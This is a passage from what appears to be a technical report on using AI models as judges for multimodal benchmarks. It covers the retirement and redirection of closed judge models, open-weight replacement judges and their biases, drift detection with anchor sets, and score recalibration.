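| Video-ChatGPT questions, earliest scores | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 |
| Video-ChatGPT questions, June 2023 to February 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 |
| Video-ChatGPT questions, SlowFast-LLaVA papers | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 23 October 2026 |
| LLaVA-Bench (COCO), first scores | gpt-4-0314, judging by the date | 26 March 2026 |
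| MM-Vet, online grading service | gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| MM-Vet v2 | GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 at the latest |
| MM-Vet, comparison of two GPT-4o snapshots | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| The same comparison | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 |
| WildVision-Bench and LiveBench | GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 at the latest |
| ReFigBench | GPT-5.4 snapshot | none announced by November 2026 |
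| MInfoVisQA | GPT-6 Astra | none announced by November 2026 |

Two of these entries rest on indirect evidence. The name of MM-Vet's judge comes from the forum reply about its grading service. Liu and colleagues published LLaVA's first scores in April 2023, two months before OpenAI announced a second version of GPT-4, so their judge was almost certainly the original version. The exact version of GPT-4 a test used matters less, because OpenAI has scheduled all versions to shut down on or before 23 October 2026.

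Readers can therefore no longer use OpenAI's standard API to reproduce LLaVA's 85.1%, the original MM-Vet scores, or any video score that the Video-ChatGPT script produced with GPT-3.5. A new judge can grade the tested model's answers if they still exist, but this doesn't check the original scores.

The shutdowns also mean that some earlier questions can no longer be answered directly. If the version of a GPT-3.5 judge wasn't named, nobody can now identify it by comparing versions, as Zhang and colleagues did for Video-LLaVA. LinVT-Blip3-4B's lead over SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5 will remain uncertain unless somebody graded both with the same version before October. Nobody can now test jh-parking's drop on MM-Vet by sending the same file to OpenAI's own gpt-4-0613.

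The two later GPT-4o snapshots remain available until 14 January, so anyone who depends on scores from them has until then to grade stored answers again.

### Old names that lead to new models

When a retired model returns an error, the developer knows that the judge is gone. But some providers send the request to a newer model instead, so the script keeps running with a different judge and the developer may not notice.

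In 2025, Google twice redirected a dated model name to a newer model. It released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 through its paid API on 4 April. According to Google's release notes, the name pointed to a newer preview from 6 May and to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro from 26 June. A script that kept using the dated name could have used three different judges in under three months.

The practice now extends to models that were never previews. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as generally available on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, 56 days later, it announced that the model was deprecated and that requests now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, Google said the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, 29 days after Google announced the change.

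Google gave 11 days' notice before it redirected the name gemini-3-pro-preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OneDayAgent's score fell by about three points after the same change of judge. Its researchers knew they had switched judges, but a team that missed Google's notice could have published the lower score as a result from the original judge.

Azure also upgrades some customers' deployments automatically. On 31 March 2026, it moved standard regional deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, which is safer for a test because the deployment then stops working when the model retires instead of switching to another model.

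### The end of OpenAI's hosted graders

OpenAI is also closing its Evals platform, which many developers used to define tests and run graders on OpenAI's servers. The company announced the closure on 3 June 2026. It planned to make existing tests read-only on 31 October and to shut down the platform's dashboard and API, along with the graders used with them, on 30 November.

Developers can still use an OpenAI model as a judge by putting the same instructions in a script and sending them through the ordinary API. OpenAI also offers a guide for moving to Promptfoo, another testing tool. The greater risk is losing the exact procedure. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts to shut down on the same day, so a script that called a grading prompt by its identifier needs a copy of the wording.

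Developers also lose judges they have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples, because OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same schedule as its base model. From 6 January 2027, even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform, so they can't train a replacement there.

### How the providers' policies compare

The table compares the normal rules for generally available models. The rules for Azure and Google's cloud date from May 2026.

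| Service | Notice of retirement | Request to a retired model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | at least six months, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three | refused |
| Anthropic API | at least 60 days | error |
| Google Gemini API | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, same day for Gemini 3.7 Flash | sent to a newer model in both cases |
| Google Cloud | date announced after the next stable version comes out | usually an error |
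| Microsoft Azure | date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | error, or an automatic upgrade on standard deployments |

Azure's policy is the easiest to plan around, because a developer can look up a model's retirement date before choosing it as the judge. But Microsoft doesn't grant extensions, and the replacement may become available only about 90 days before the old model retires. Anthropic gives an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, generally a year after release. The notice it actually gives has shortened from 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 to 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5.

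The same model can also retire on different dates on different platforms. In June 2026, Microsoft listed 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1, three months before OpenAI's date. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude models. If a paper names only the snapshot, readers can't tell from the paper where it is still available.

Providers have a practical reason to retire models. Answering requests promptly requires keeping a model ready on expensive chips, even when few people use it. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones and acknowledges that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". OpenAI cited declining use when it announced an earlier group of shutdowns in 2025.

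### Whether this is enough to repeat a measurement

A researcher who wants to repeat a measurement months or years later needs to send the same stored answers to the same judge. Another team needs access to those answers and that judge to check the result.

Advance notice gives a team time to grade its answers with the old and new judges while both are available. Ninety days is plenty for the 218 answers in MM-Vet, but only if someone sees the notice. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model, so researchers who finished their grading in 2024 may not get the email, nor would a reader who wants to check the result.

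A suggested replacement keeps a script running, but it isn't the same judge. The recommendation can also change before the old model is shut down. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. Two teams that followed the official advice a few months apart could end up with different judges.

Dedicated capacity comes closest to meeting the need. OpenAI says some developers may be able to reserve computing power and keep using a model after its shutdown. They have to ask its sales team, and OpenAI doesn't publish a price or promise that every model will be available. Even if one laboratory gets this arrangement, other teams would need their own to check its scores.

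Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models for the long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Repeating a measurement therefore remains possible in principle, but researchers can't do it without access to the old model. Grading doesn't need an immediate reply, so a provider could load an old model once a month to grade a queue of stored answers. None of the policies compared here includes such a service.

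## Replacing the closed judge with an open-weight model

A developer who keeps a copy of an open-weight judge can run it again years later, even if its creator has since changed or retired it. The judge may still be inaccurate, though. In tests of open-weight judges as substitutes for closed ones, some gave verdicts close to the closed judge's and others failed completely.

### What stored weights fix

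*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for replacing a closed judge: the fees, the need to send sensitive material to another company, and unannounced updates. Running an open-weight judge on one's own machines removes the last two. The weights stay the same until somebody replaces the file, and another team can confirm that it has the same file by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents). Images and reference answers also stay with the developer. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that may not want to share their own charts with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

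The developer also controls the temperature and can read the token probabilities, which some of the newest closed models no longer allow. But not everyone can run a large judge. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes of memory, so it doesn't fit on one 80-gigabyte chip.

The same weights can still produce different scores because of random sampling or a change of chip or software. But a developer who runs the server can install software like Thinking Machines' modified version, which removes the variation caused by batch size.

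Stored weights also preserve the judge's faults. A judge that favours long answers today will still favour them in five years.

### How a model learns to grade

Any open-weight vision model can be prompted to act as a judge, but small ones often judge badly. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, for example, tended to repeat one verdict, such as a score of 6 on one test and "tie" on another. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained this model and its 72-billion-parameter version specifically for grading.

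The researchers first collected images and questions from eight public datasets, and took most of the answers to be graded from an existing collection of replies by 12 models. The grading prompts came from seven existing tests, including MM-Vet, WildVision-Bench and the In-the-Wild part of LLaVA-Bench. Where a test used a text-only judge, the researchers rewrote its prompt to refer to the image. GPT-4o wrote reference answers for the prompts that needed them.

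GPT-4o then gave each answer a score and a reason, which produced 72,782 training examples. In one example, a model had described a photograph of a small train with four red cars in a park. The training reply gives the description 85 points and says that it should have mentioned the building and the fence, and that the train is standing still.

Another 40,100 examples compare two answers. One compares the same description of the train, which has four cars, with a description that has six, and the correct verdict favors the one with four. The verdicts for 25,000 of these comparisons, including 5,000 ties, came from GPT-4V's ratings. The other 15,100 verdicts came from people, who had either chosen between two answers or corrected a model's answer. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for all the verdicts.

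In the last step, the model learns to reproduce the replies. If $x$ is everything the judge receives and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the verdict and the reason, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This makes the words and numbers in the training replies more probable. $L$ is low when the model copies GPT-4o closely, whether or not GPT-4o graded the answer correctly. Xiong and colleagues trained on each example once, in batches of 32, which updated the model's weights about 3,500 times.

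The table compares the models before and after training. The first column of results covers 14,174 answers to the seven tests whose prompts appeared in the training data. The second covers 2,000 pairs of answers from the WildVision website, with ties excluded. The third uses *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, whose grading tasks the model had not seen in training.

| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores | Same choice as people | Correlation with human scores |
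|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 | 64.0% | 0.151 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 72.2% | 0.314 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 | 70.8% | 0.287 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 73.6% | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | – | 73.4% | 0.439 |

Training helped the small model most. On the website's pairs, the larger LLaVA-Critic agreed with people as often as GPT-4o did, but it was still somewhat behind GPT-4o on unfamiliar grading tasks.

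Xiong and colleagues also reran GPT-4V on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* with that study's code. The correlation between GPT-4V's scores and human scores was 0.424, compared with 0.490 in the original study. The model, the settings or the platform could explain the difference, and outsiders can't rerun the original GPT-4V to find out which.

### What a judge inherits from its labels

GPT-4o or GPT-4V supplied about 87% of the verdicts used to train LLaVA-Critic. If GPT-4o scores a certain kind of mistake too leniently, LLaVA-Critic probably learned to do the same. GPT-4o also wrote reference answers, so LLaVA-Critic may have learned to favour answers that resemble GPT-4o's. A high correlation with GPT-4o doesn't rule out these faults, because copying them raises the correlation.

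The reasons should also be treated with some caution. For the comparisons, GPT-4o was given the preferred answer and had to justify the choice, so its explanation may differ from people's own reasons.

Before LLaVA-Critic, *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained text judges on GPT-4's verdicts for 100,000 questions. The judges agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, which the paper compares favourably with a maximum of 82% agreement between people in another study. The comparison is misleading because the judges had learned to imitate GPT-4, while the people had formed their opinions separately.

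Zhu and colleagues reduced some biases during training. To reduce position bias, they added copies of the training pairs with the two answers and their scores swapped. They also found that a judge trained without reference answers did badly when given one, and that a judge trained with reference answers did badly without one, so they included both kinds of example in the training data. Developers can use these methods only against faults that somebody has noticed.

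The labels can come from people instead. In *OpenING*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained IntJudge, a judge based on Qwen2-VL-7B, to compare responses that combine text and generated images, such as illustrated travel guides. They used 6,014 human comparisons and added 25,982 automatically labelled pairs. In each of the added pairs, the response from a model that had seen the reference answer was labelled the winner over one from a model that hadn't.

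IntJudge chose the same response as people 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.1% for GPT-4o and 61.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B without the training. Its agreement was 80.8% for comparisons involving systems whose responses were not in its training data, still well above GPT-4o's.

Zhou and colleagues say that GPT-4o is biased toward its own output. As a judge, it gave the system built from GPT-4o and an image generator a win rate of 85.7%, while people gave it 78.4%. IntJudge, which was not trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, gave that system 85.0%. Self-preference therefore can't fully explain the overrating, and training on human labels didn't prevent it.

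### The same 9,000 explanations under two judges

LLaVA-Critic's scores were close to GPT-4o's on average, but a developer also needs to know whether a substitute judge would change a test's result. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* by grading a whole benchmark twice.

They collected 1,000 social media videos that look like nonsense but have a point, often a joke or satire. In one, an artist starts with his paper upright and turns it sideways when he sees the person he is about to draw, implying that the sitter is too wide. Eight models and one human annotator explained each video, giving 9,000 explanations. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B graded every explanation using the same prompt, the video, its soundtrack and a human-written reference explanation. Each judge awarded up to 12 points for capturing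 the meaning and using the right evidence, and deducted points for invented, literal or vague explanations.

| Source of the explanations | Gemini: score (rank) | Qwen3-Omni: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 8.00 (1) | 11.89 (1) |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 5.36 (2) | 10.22 (2) |
| Qwen3-Omni, no thinking | 4.98 (3) | 10.13 (3) |
| EchoInk-R1 7B | 3.11 (4) | 6.74 (5) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 3.02 (5) | 6.43 (6) |
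| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.31 (6) | 5.03 (8) |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.69 (7) | 3.25 (9) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.64 (8) | 6.19 (7) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.74 (9) | 8.16 (4) |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.70. Most of the disagreement comes from MiniCPM-o-2.6, which was last with the closed judge and fourth with the open one. Without it, the correlation would be 0.93.

MiniCPM's explanations averaged 321 words, while the other sources averaged between 24 and 70. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this length. Across all explanations, Qwen3-Omni's scores rose slightly with length (a correlation of 0.14) and Gemini's fell slightly (−0.16). Wang and colleagues conclude that the open judge is a safe substitute for answers of ordinary length.

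The explanation is plausible, but these correlations are weak. Nearly all the very long answers also came from one model, MiniCPM, so something else about its answers could have led Qwen3-Omni to score them higher. Shortening the answers without changing their meaning and grading them again would be a better test.

Qwen3-Omni also judged models from its own family. Both judges ranked the two Qwen3-Omni systems second and third, so family bias can't explain those ranks. But Gemini ranked the smallest Qwen model below both Gemma models, while Qwen3-Omni ranked it above both, so a small family bias remains possible.

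The scores changed far more than the ranks. Qwen3-Omni accepted 62.0% of the explanations as matching the intended meaning, while Gemini accepted 36.8%. The gap between the human annotator and the best model was 2.64 points with Gemini and 1.67 with Qwen3-Omni, so using only the open judge would have made the models look closer to human level.

Wang and colleagues compared Gemini's and Qwen3-Omni's verdicts with a person's on 200 pairs of explanations. The options were that one explanation was better, both were good or both were poor. Gemini gave the same verdict as the person in 68% of pairs and Qwen3-Omni in 41%. A judge that always answered "both poor" would have matched the person in 69%, because the person gave that verdict for 138 pairs. Gemini was clearly the better judge, but its agreement with the person was only moderate when corrected for chance, at 0.41 compared with 0.13 for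 Qwen3-Omni.

### Thirteen small judges on charts

Other open-weight judges can do much worse than Qwen3-Omni. Laskar and colleagues tested 13 open-weight vision models with 2 to 9 billion parameters as judges. The models compared chart answers and captions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, and the study used GPT-4o's choices as one standard for evaluating them. The table shows how often six of the judges made the same choice as GPT-4o.

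| Judge | Answers to questions | Captions on chart layout | Captions on trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 75.1% | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 67.6% | 78.5% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.6% | 28.5% | 2.5% |
| Idefics-9B | 20.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A judge that picked one of two answers at random would agree with GPT-4o about half the time, so PaliGemma's zero agreement probably comes from unreadable replies rather than a consistent preference for the worse answer. Laskar and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if their script couldn't read it, and they found that the weakest judges often ignored the instructions or used the wrong format. Such models are still useless as judges without further work, but the figures are weak evidence of whether they can tell a good caption from a bad one.

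LLaVA-Critic-7B did best overall, which supports training a model specifically for grading. Part of its lead could come from training on GPT-4o's verdicts, since GPT-4o was also one of the two standards. The other standard, the largest LLaVA-Critic, is from the same model family, so that comparison could be biased too.

A test with answers from neither of those models gave a very different result. For 400 charts, Laskar and colleagues wrote one response that followed detailed instructions on format and length, and one with similar content that ignored them. LLaVA-Critic-7B picked the response that followed the instructions only 45.5% of the time. Qwen2-VL-7B did so 87.0% of the time, and mPLUG-Owl3-7B, a middling judge of captions, 93.5%. They suggest that LLaVA-Critic's training data contained no examples of this kind.

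### Combining several open judges

If one open-weight judge is unreliable, a developer can use several and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time.

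Ruan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with open-weight judges on a text-only benchmark of long professional documents, such as summaries of legal cases. For each item on an expert's checklist, the judge checks whether the model's document contains the same information as a reference document. The researchers measured how closely the open-weight judges' scores followed GPT-4o's.

Llama 3.1 8B reached a correlation of 0.65, Qwen2.5-7B 0.78 and Mistral Nemo 0.80. A majority vote of the three reached 0.82 but took three times as many calls as Mistral Nemo alone. The gain was small, probably because the judges shared many of their mistakes. A single larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.88. Agreement was lowest on the two hardest legal tasks, and Ruan and colleagues recommend a large judge for those.

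### A closed judge or people as the standard

Ruan and colleagues treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth. They had found high agreement between GPT-4o and another closed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the open-weight judge's correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o still shows only how closely it matches GPT-4o, not how often it is right.

The two can be far apart. Suppose a closed judge picks the better of two answers with accuracy $a$, and an open-weight judge agrees with it on a share $g$ of the pairs. The open judge's accuracy $a'$ then lies somewhere in the range

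$$a - (1 - g) \;\le\; a' \;\le\; a + (1 - g)$$

as long as those limits stay between 0 and 1. The best closed judges in *Multimodal RewardBench* were right 72% of the time. An open-weight judge that agreed with one of them on 80% of those pairs could be right on anything from 52% to 92%. It would be at the low end if every disagreement were its own mistake, and at the high end if every disagreement corrected one of the closed judge's.

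An open-weight model that matches a closed judge can also reproduce its known faults. *VIABLE* (2026) tests judges on descriptions meant to help people with impaired vision. In its test of self-preference, GPT-5.4 chose its own answer 94.2% of the time, so a perfect copy of that judge would favor GPT-5.4's answers just as often.

Agreement with the closed judge is the right test of a substitute when a developer wants to keep using an old scale, for example to compare a new model's scores with those GPT-4o gave last year. The substitute should then match GPT-4o's scores even where they are too lenient. If the developer wants to find out which model gives better answers, they should compare the judge's scores with human ratings.

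The answers in that comparison need to contain realistic mistakes. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, asked four open-weight models to choose between a true and a false statement about each of 400 videos. For one video, the true statement was that some jars were partly hidden when a phone first appeared. In one false version the phone never appeared, and in another the jars were fully visible. A judge can reject the first false version by finding the phone, but it has to look at the jars to reject the second.

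Weng and Huang found that the best judge for one kind of false statement, denied events, wasn't the best for another, wrong details, which are the mistakes models mostly make. The judge chosen for its results on denied events was 8.9 percentage points less accurate on wrong details than the one chosen for its results on those. When they used each judge to pick the best of a model's answers, the first brought only about half as much improvement as the second.

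Asking the judge for written reasoning greatly improved three of the four models on artificial videos where every event was clearly marked. On real videos it brought no significant improvement, and it lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on denied events by 23.5 points. Developers therefore have to test whether written reasoning helps their judge before making it the default.

### How trained judges age

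A judge with fixed weights can become less accurate because the models it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using text questions on mathematics and general knowledge. They sorted models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics questions, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%.

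For each question, they paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed just by recognizing the better model. They trained some judges on pairs from the older group and others on pairs from the newer group, with explanations by GPT-4o. A judge got credit only if it picked the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, which a random guesser would do 25% of the time. The table shows the results for the largest judge, based on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, on mathematics questions it had not seen.

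| Training | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Older models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Newer models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge trained on older answers did 6.2 points worse on newer ones. Outdated training doesn't explain all of that loss, because newer answers seem harder to judge, and even the untrained model did 2.7 points worse on them. The 5.9-point gain from training on newer answers is better evidence that a trained judge becomes outdated, since it comes from comparing two judges on the same answers. On the general knowledge questions, the corresponding gain was 4.4 points.

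The judge trained on newer answers did only 2.9 points worse on older answers than the judge trained on those, so updating the training data does little harm to the grading of older models. But the updated judge is a new version with its own standard, and its scores need the same caution as scores from a new closed model. With an open-weight judge, though, the developer decides when to switch and can keep the old version.

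Singh and colleagues also tried a cheaper update, in which they continued training an old judge on newer answers instead of starting again. They recommend it as a balanced solution, but in their detailed results on new questions, it improved accuracy less than starting again with newer answers. Continued training raised a Llama judge's accuracy on newer answers from 33.9% to 37.2%, compared with 40.9% from starting again. The large Mistral judge rose from 65.4% to 66.1%, compared with 69.7% from starting again. A smaller Mistral judge didn't improve with continued training, while starting again gave 59.2%.

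New questions lowered accuracy more than newer models did. The large Mistral judge trained on newer answers was right 81.3% of the time on fresh answers to questions from its training data, compared with 71.1% on new questions. A trained judge is therefore likely to do better on a fixed test set it was trained on than on a set like LiveBench, which changes every month. None of these experiments used images or video, so the size of the effect for them is unknown.

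### What it costs to run one

An open-weight judge has no fee per call, but it needs a GPU. Grading all 9,000 explanations of the social media videos with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $24.21 at list prices, or about a quarter of a cent each. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the same money pays for about 12 hours. Qwen3-Omni would have to grade an explanation about every five seconds on one GPU to cost no more than Gemini.

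Some judges are much faster than that. The smallest JudgeLM compared 5,000 pairs of text answers in three minutes on eight GPUs, which would cost about 80 cents at the same rate. Others are slower or have more to do. The tests in *VIABLE* took about 167 GPU hours per model, or $334. A laboratory with idle GPUs pays little more than the electricity, but for one that has to rent them, a cheap closed judge may cost less.

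## Keeping scores comparable while using a closed judge

Developers can't stop a provider from changing or retiring a closed judge. They can still measure the effect on scores by recording how each score was produced, regrading a fixed set of answers on a schedule, and running the old and new judges side by side before switching.

### What to record and store

| Record | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Exact model name, provider and serving platform | Another team can call the same judge, or see that it no longer exists |
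| Dates of grading | Readers can work out which model an alias pointed to, and whether a score came before or after a known bug fix |
| Full prompt, including any text the software adds | A rewording can't pass for a change in the judge |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, image size or number of video frames, and number of repeats | Another team can repeat the procedure as well as the call |
| Rule for blocked or unreadable replies | Missing grades don't become unexplained zeros |
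| Every answer and every judge reply | A later judge can grade the same answers, and the developer can compare the two judges question by question |

Part of the prompt may come from software the developer didn't write. Guo ran the Claude judges through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool, which adds its own instructions. When Guo replaced those instructions with a single line, Opus 4.6's acceptance rate for conference papers fell from 82% to 57%. Opus 5.5's rating didn't change for any of the 24 papers.

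Stored replies can help explain why a total score changed. They would have shown whether the reported drop on MM-Vet came from a few blocked answers or from slightly lower marks on many. After the judge is shut down, the developer can still compare its old scores with a new judge's, but can no longer measure its run-to-run variation or have it grade anything new.

### Grading an anchor set on a schedule

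An anchor set is a fixed collection of stored answers that the judge regrades at intervals. The answers never change, so if their average score changes by more than the usual variation between runs, the cause must be the judge, its platform or the grading script.

Sunkavalli had every judge grade 12 fixed essays at temperature zero at three points in the study, and planned to discard data if a judge's pattern of scores shifted. The only problem this check caught was the withdrawal of Claude Sonnet 4, which any failed request would have revealed. The result therefore provides no evidence that 12 essays are enough to detect a subtle change.

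Better evidence comes from a simulation with the essay scores Sunkavalli had already collected. It repeatedly drew $m$ essays that both versions of a judge had graded, and tested whether the average difference was too large for chance:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average change in score and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 marks out of 1,000, required about 100 essays. When the version had not changed, the test gave a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time. Each score was an average of three gradings, so comparing two versions on 20 essays takes 120 calls.

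The set should be large enough to detect the smallest change that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$ with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs roughly

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.8\, s_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Suppose answers score between 0 and 1 and the changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.15. Detecting a shift of five percentage points then requires 71 anchors, and detecting one of two points requires 441.

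Frequent checking also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% risk of one, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 independent monthly checks is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

### Whether the model or the judge has changed

When a judge continuously grades a product's answers and the scores fall, either the product or the judge may have changed. Li designed a method for finding out which one did. Developers who test successive checkpoints have the same problem.

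Li's solution is a set of anchors that people have graded. After every fifth new answer, the current judge grades a randomly chosen anchor, and the software compares the judge's score with the human one. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap between the judge and human scores suggests that the judge has changed.

To allow constant checking, Li treats the evidence as winnings from a series of bets that the judge has changed. Let $y$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ the human score, both between 0 and 1. The software rescales the gap to $g = (y - h + 1)/2$ and compares it with $g_0$, the average when monitoring began. A bet that the judge has become harsher multiplies the winnings by

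$$e = 1 + \lambda (g_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score arrives. If the judge hasn't changed, $e$ averages 1, so the bets have no expected profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that winnings which start at 1 will *ever* reach a level $c$ to at most $1/c$. That limit holds however often somebody looks, which is what it means for a test to stay valid under continuous checking.

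For example, suppose a judge gives one score per answer and the developer accepts a 10% risk of ever having a false alarm. The developer runs one series of bets that the judge has become harsher and another that it has become more lenient, and the alarm comes when the winnings from either series reach 20. If the judge used to match people on average but now scores every anchor 0.2 too low, $g_0$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, each anchor multiplies the winnings from the bets on a harsher judge by 1.1, so the alarm comes after 32 anchors.

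A similar betting test monitors the scores of new answers. If only that test raises an alarm, the software waits for a set number of further answers in case the test on the anchors raises one too. If it does, the software attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the product.

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and text summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 items. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through, which raised most scores slightly. With 200 anchors, the method detected the switch in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. The typical delay was about 500 items, or 100 anchor gradings. With 50 anchors, graded a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four of 60 streams of each kind. In 60 streams without a change, it gave two false alarms, whereas an ordinary test repeated after every anchor gave false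 alarms in 75% of the chatbot streams.

The Gemini switch was an easy case for the method because the new judge was more lenient, and the test on new answers detects only falling scores. A stricter grading prompt was a harder case. With a wait of 50 items, the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 chatbot streams. With a wait of 300, it did so in ten chatbot streams and no summary streams. The product had also become worse in half of these streams, but Li counts "judge" as the right verdict whenever the judge has changed. The developer must then fix or replace the judge before finding out whether the product also has a problem.

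Because the method pools all the anchors, it can also miss a change that affects only one kind of question. The anchor set for an image test should therefore include each kind, such as counting, reading text and describing a scene.

### Testing a replacement before using it

When a judge has to change, Zhang and Yang recommend first having the old and new versions grade a small anchor set that includes both clearly good and clearly flawed answers. The developer then asks three questions in order, one for each kind of change Zhang and Yang describe.

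| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell answers apart? | More than half of its scores are the same, or the separation is below 0.30 | Withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | $\tau$ between the versions is lower than $\tau$ between two runs of either version | Grade everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the level changed? | The versions disagree about passing or failing more than 10% of the anchors | Recalibrate |

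The separation is the difference between the average scores of good and flawed anchors, divided by the spread of scores within each group. Zhang and Yang say the test takes about 200 calls. Their own tests of closed judges took 288 calls, because two versions each graded 48 anchors three times. Grading each anchor twice instead would take 192.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and fixed them after seeing data from the three pairs of open-weight judges. They then applied them to two new pairs, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models. The result was "recalibrate" both times, so neither pair tested whether the thresholds can identify a new judge that should be withheld. A larger sample confirmed the result for the GPT pair, but they didn't collect one for the DeepSeek pair.

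The tests on new pairs also left out the second threshold, which seems too strict. On the anchors, $\tau$ between single runs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of the same version. By the table's rule the developer should grade everything again, although Zhang and Yang concluded that recalibrating was the right response. Qwen, their main example of a change in level, also falls below the threshold. With 48 anchors, differences this small could be chance, and the rule doesn't allow for that. Grading everything again unnecessarily costs money but doesn't produce a misleading comparison.

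The other thresholds need care on an image test. The first makes sense only for anchors chosen to cover the whole range of quality. If a strong model answers 70% of the questions correctly, a good judge may give more than half of its answers full marks. The third requires a pass mark. If the test reports an average score instead, the developer can look at the shift in the average.

Zhang and Yang found that about 24 well-chosen anchors were enough to get the same diagnosis for judges that were working properly. They recommend grading a larger sample when a result is close to a threshold.

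Comparing an old judge with a new one is informative only if nothing else changes. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an exam in which GPT-5.2 updated each student's grade after every turn of a conversation. Claude Fable 5 later graded the finished transcripts and gave the same grade in only 35% of 40 cases. When GPT-5.2 also graded the finished transcripts, the results showed that the difference came from the procedure rather than the change of model. A developer who has to rewrite the prompt for a new judge should, if possible, also run the old judge with the rewritten prompt.

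### What recalibration can and can't correct

Recalibration means finding a rule that converts one judge's scores to another's scale. Suppose two judges score three descriptions of the same photograph.

| Description | Old judge | New judge | New judge minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Subtracting 0.1 from every new score restores the old average but leaves A ahead of B. As in the earlier example where the ranking changed, no conversion can reliably restore the old order.

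Some scores can be converted between judge versions in only one direction. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o tended to give 1.0 to MM-Vet answers that the May snapshot had given 0.9. A developer can raise an old 0.9 to 1.0, but can't tell whether a new 1.0 would have been 0.9 or 1.0 under the May snapshot.

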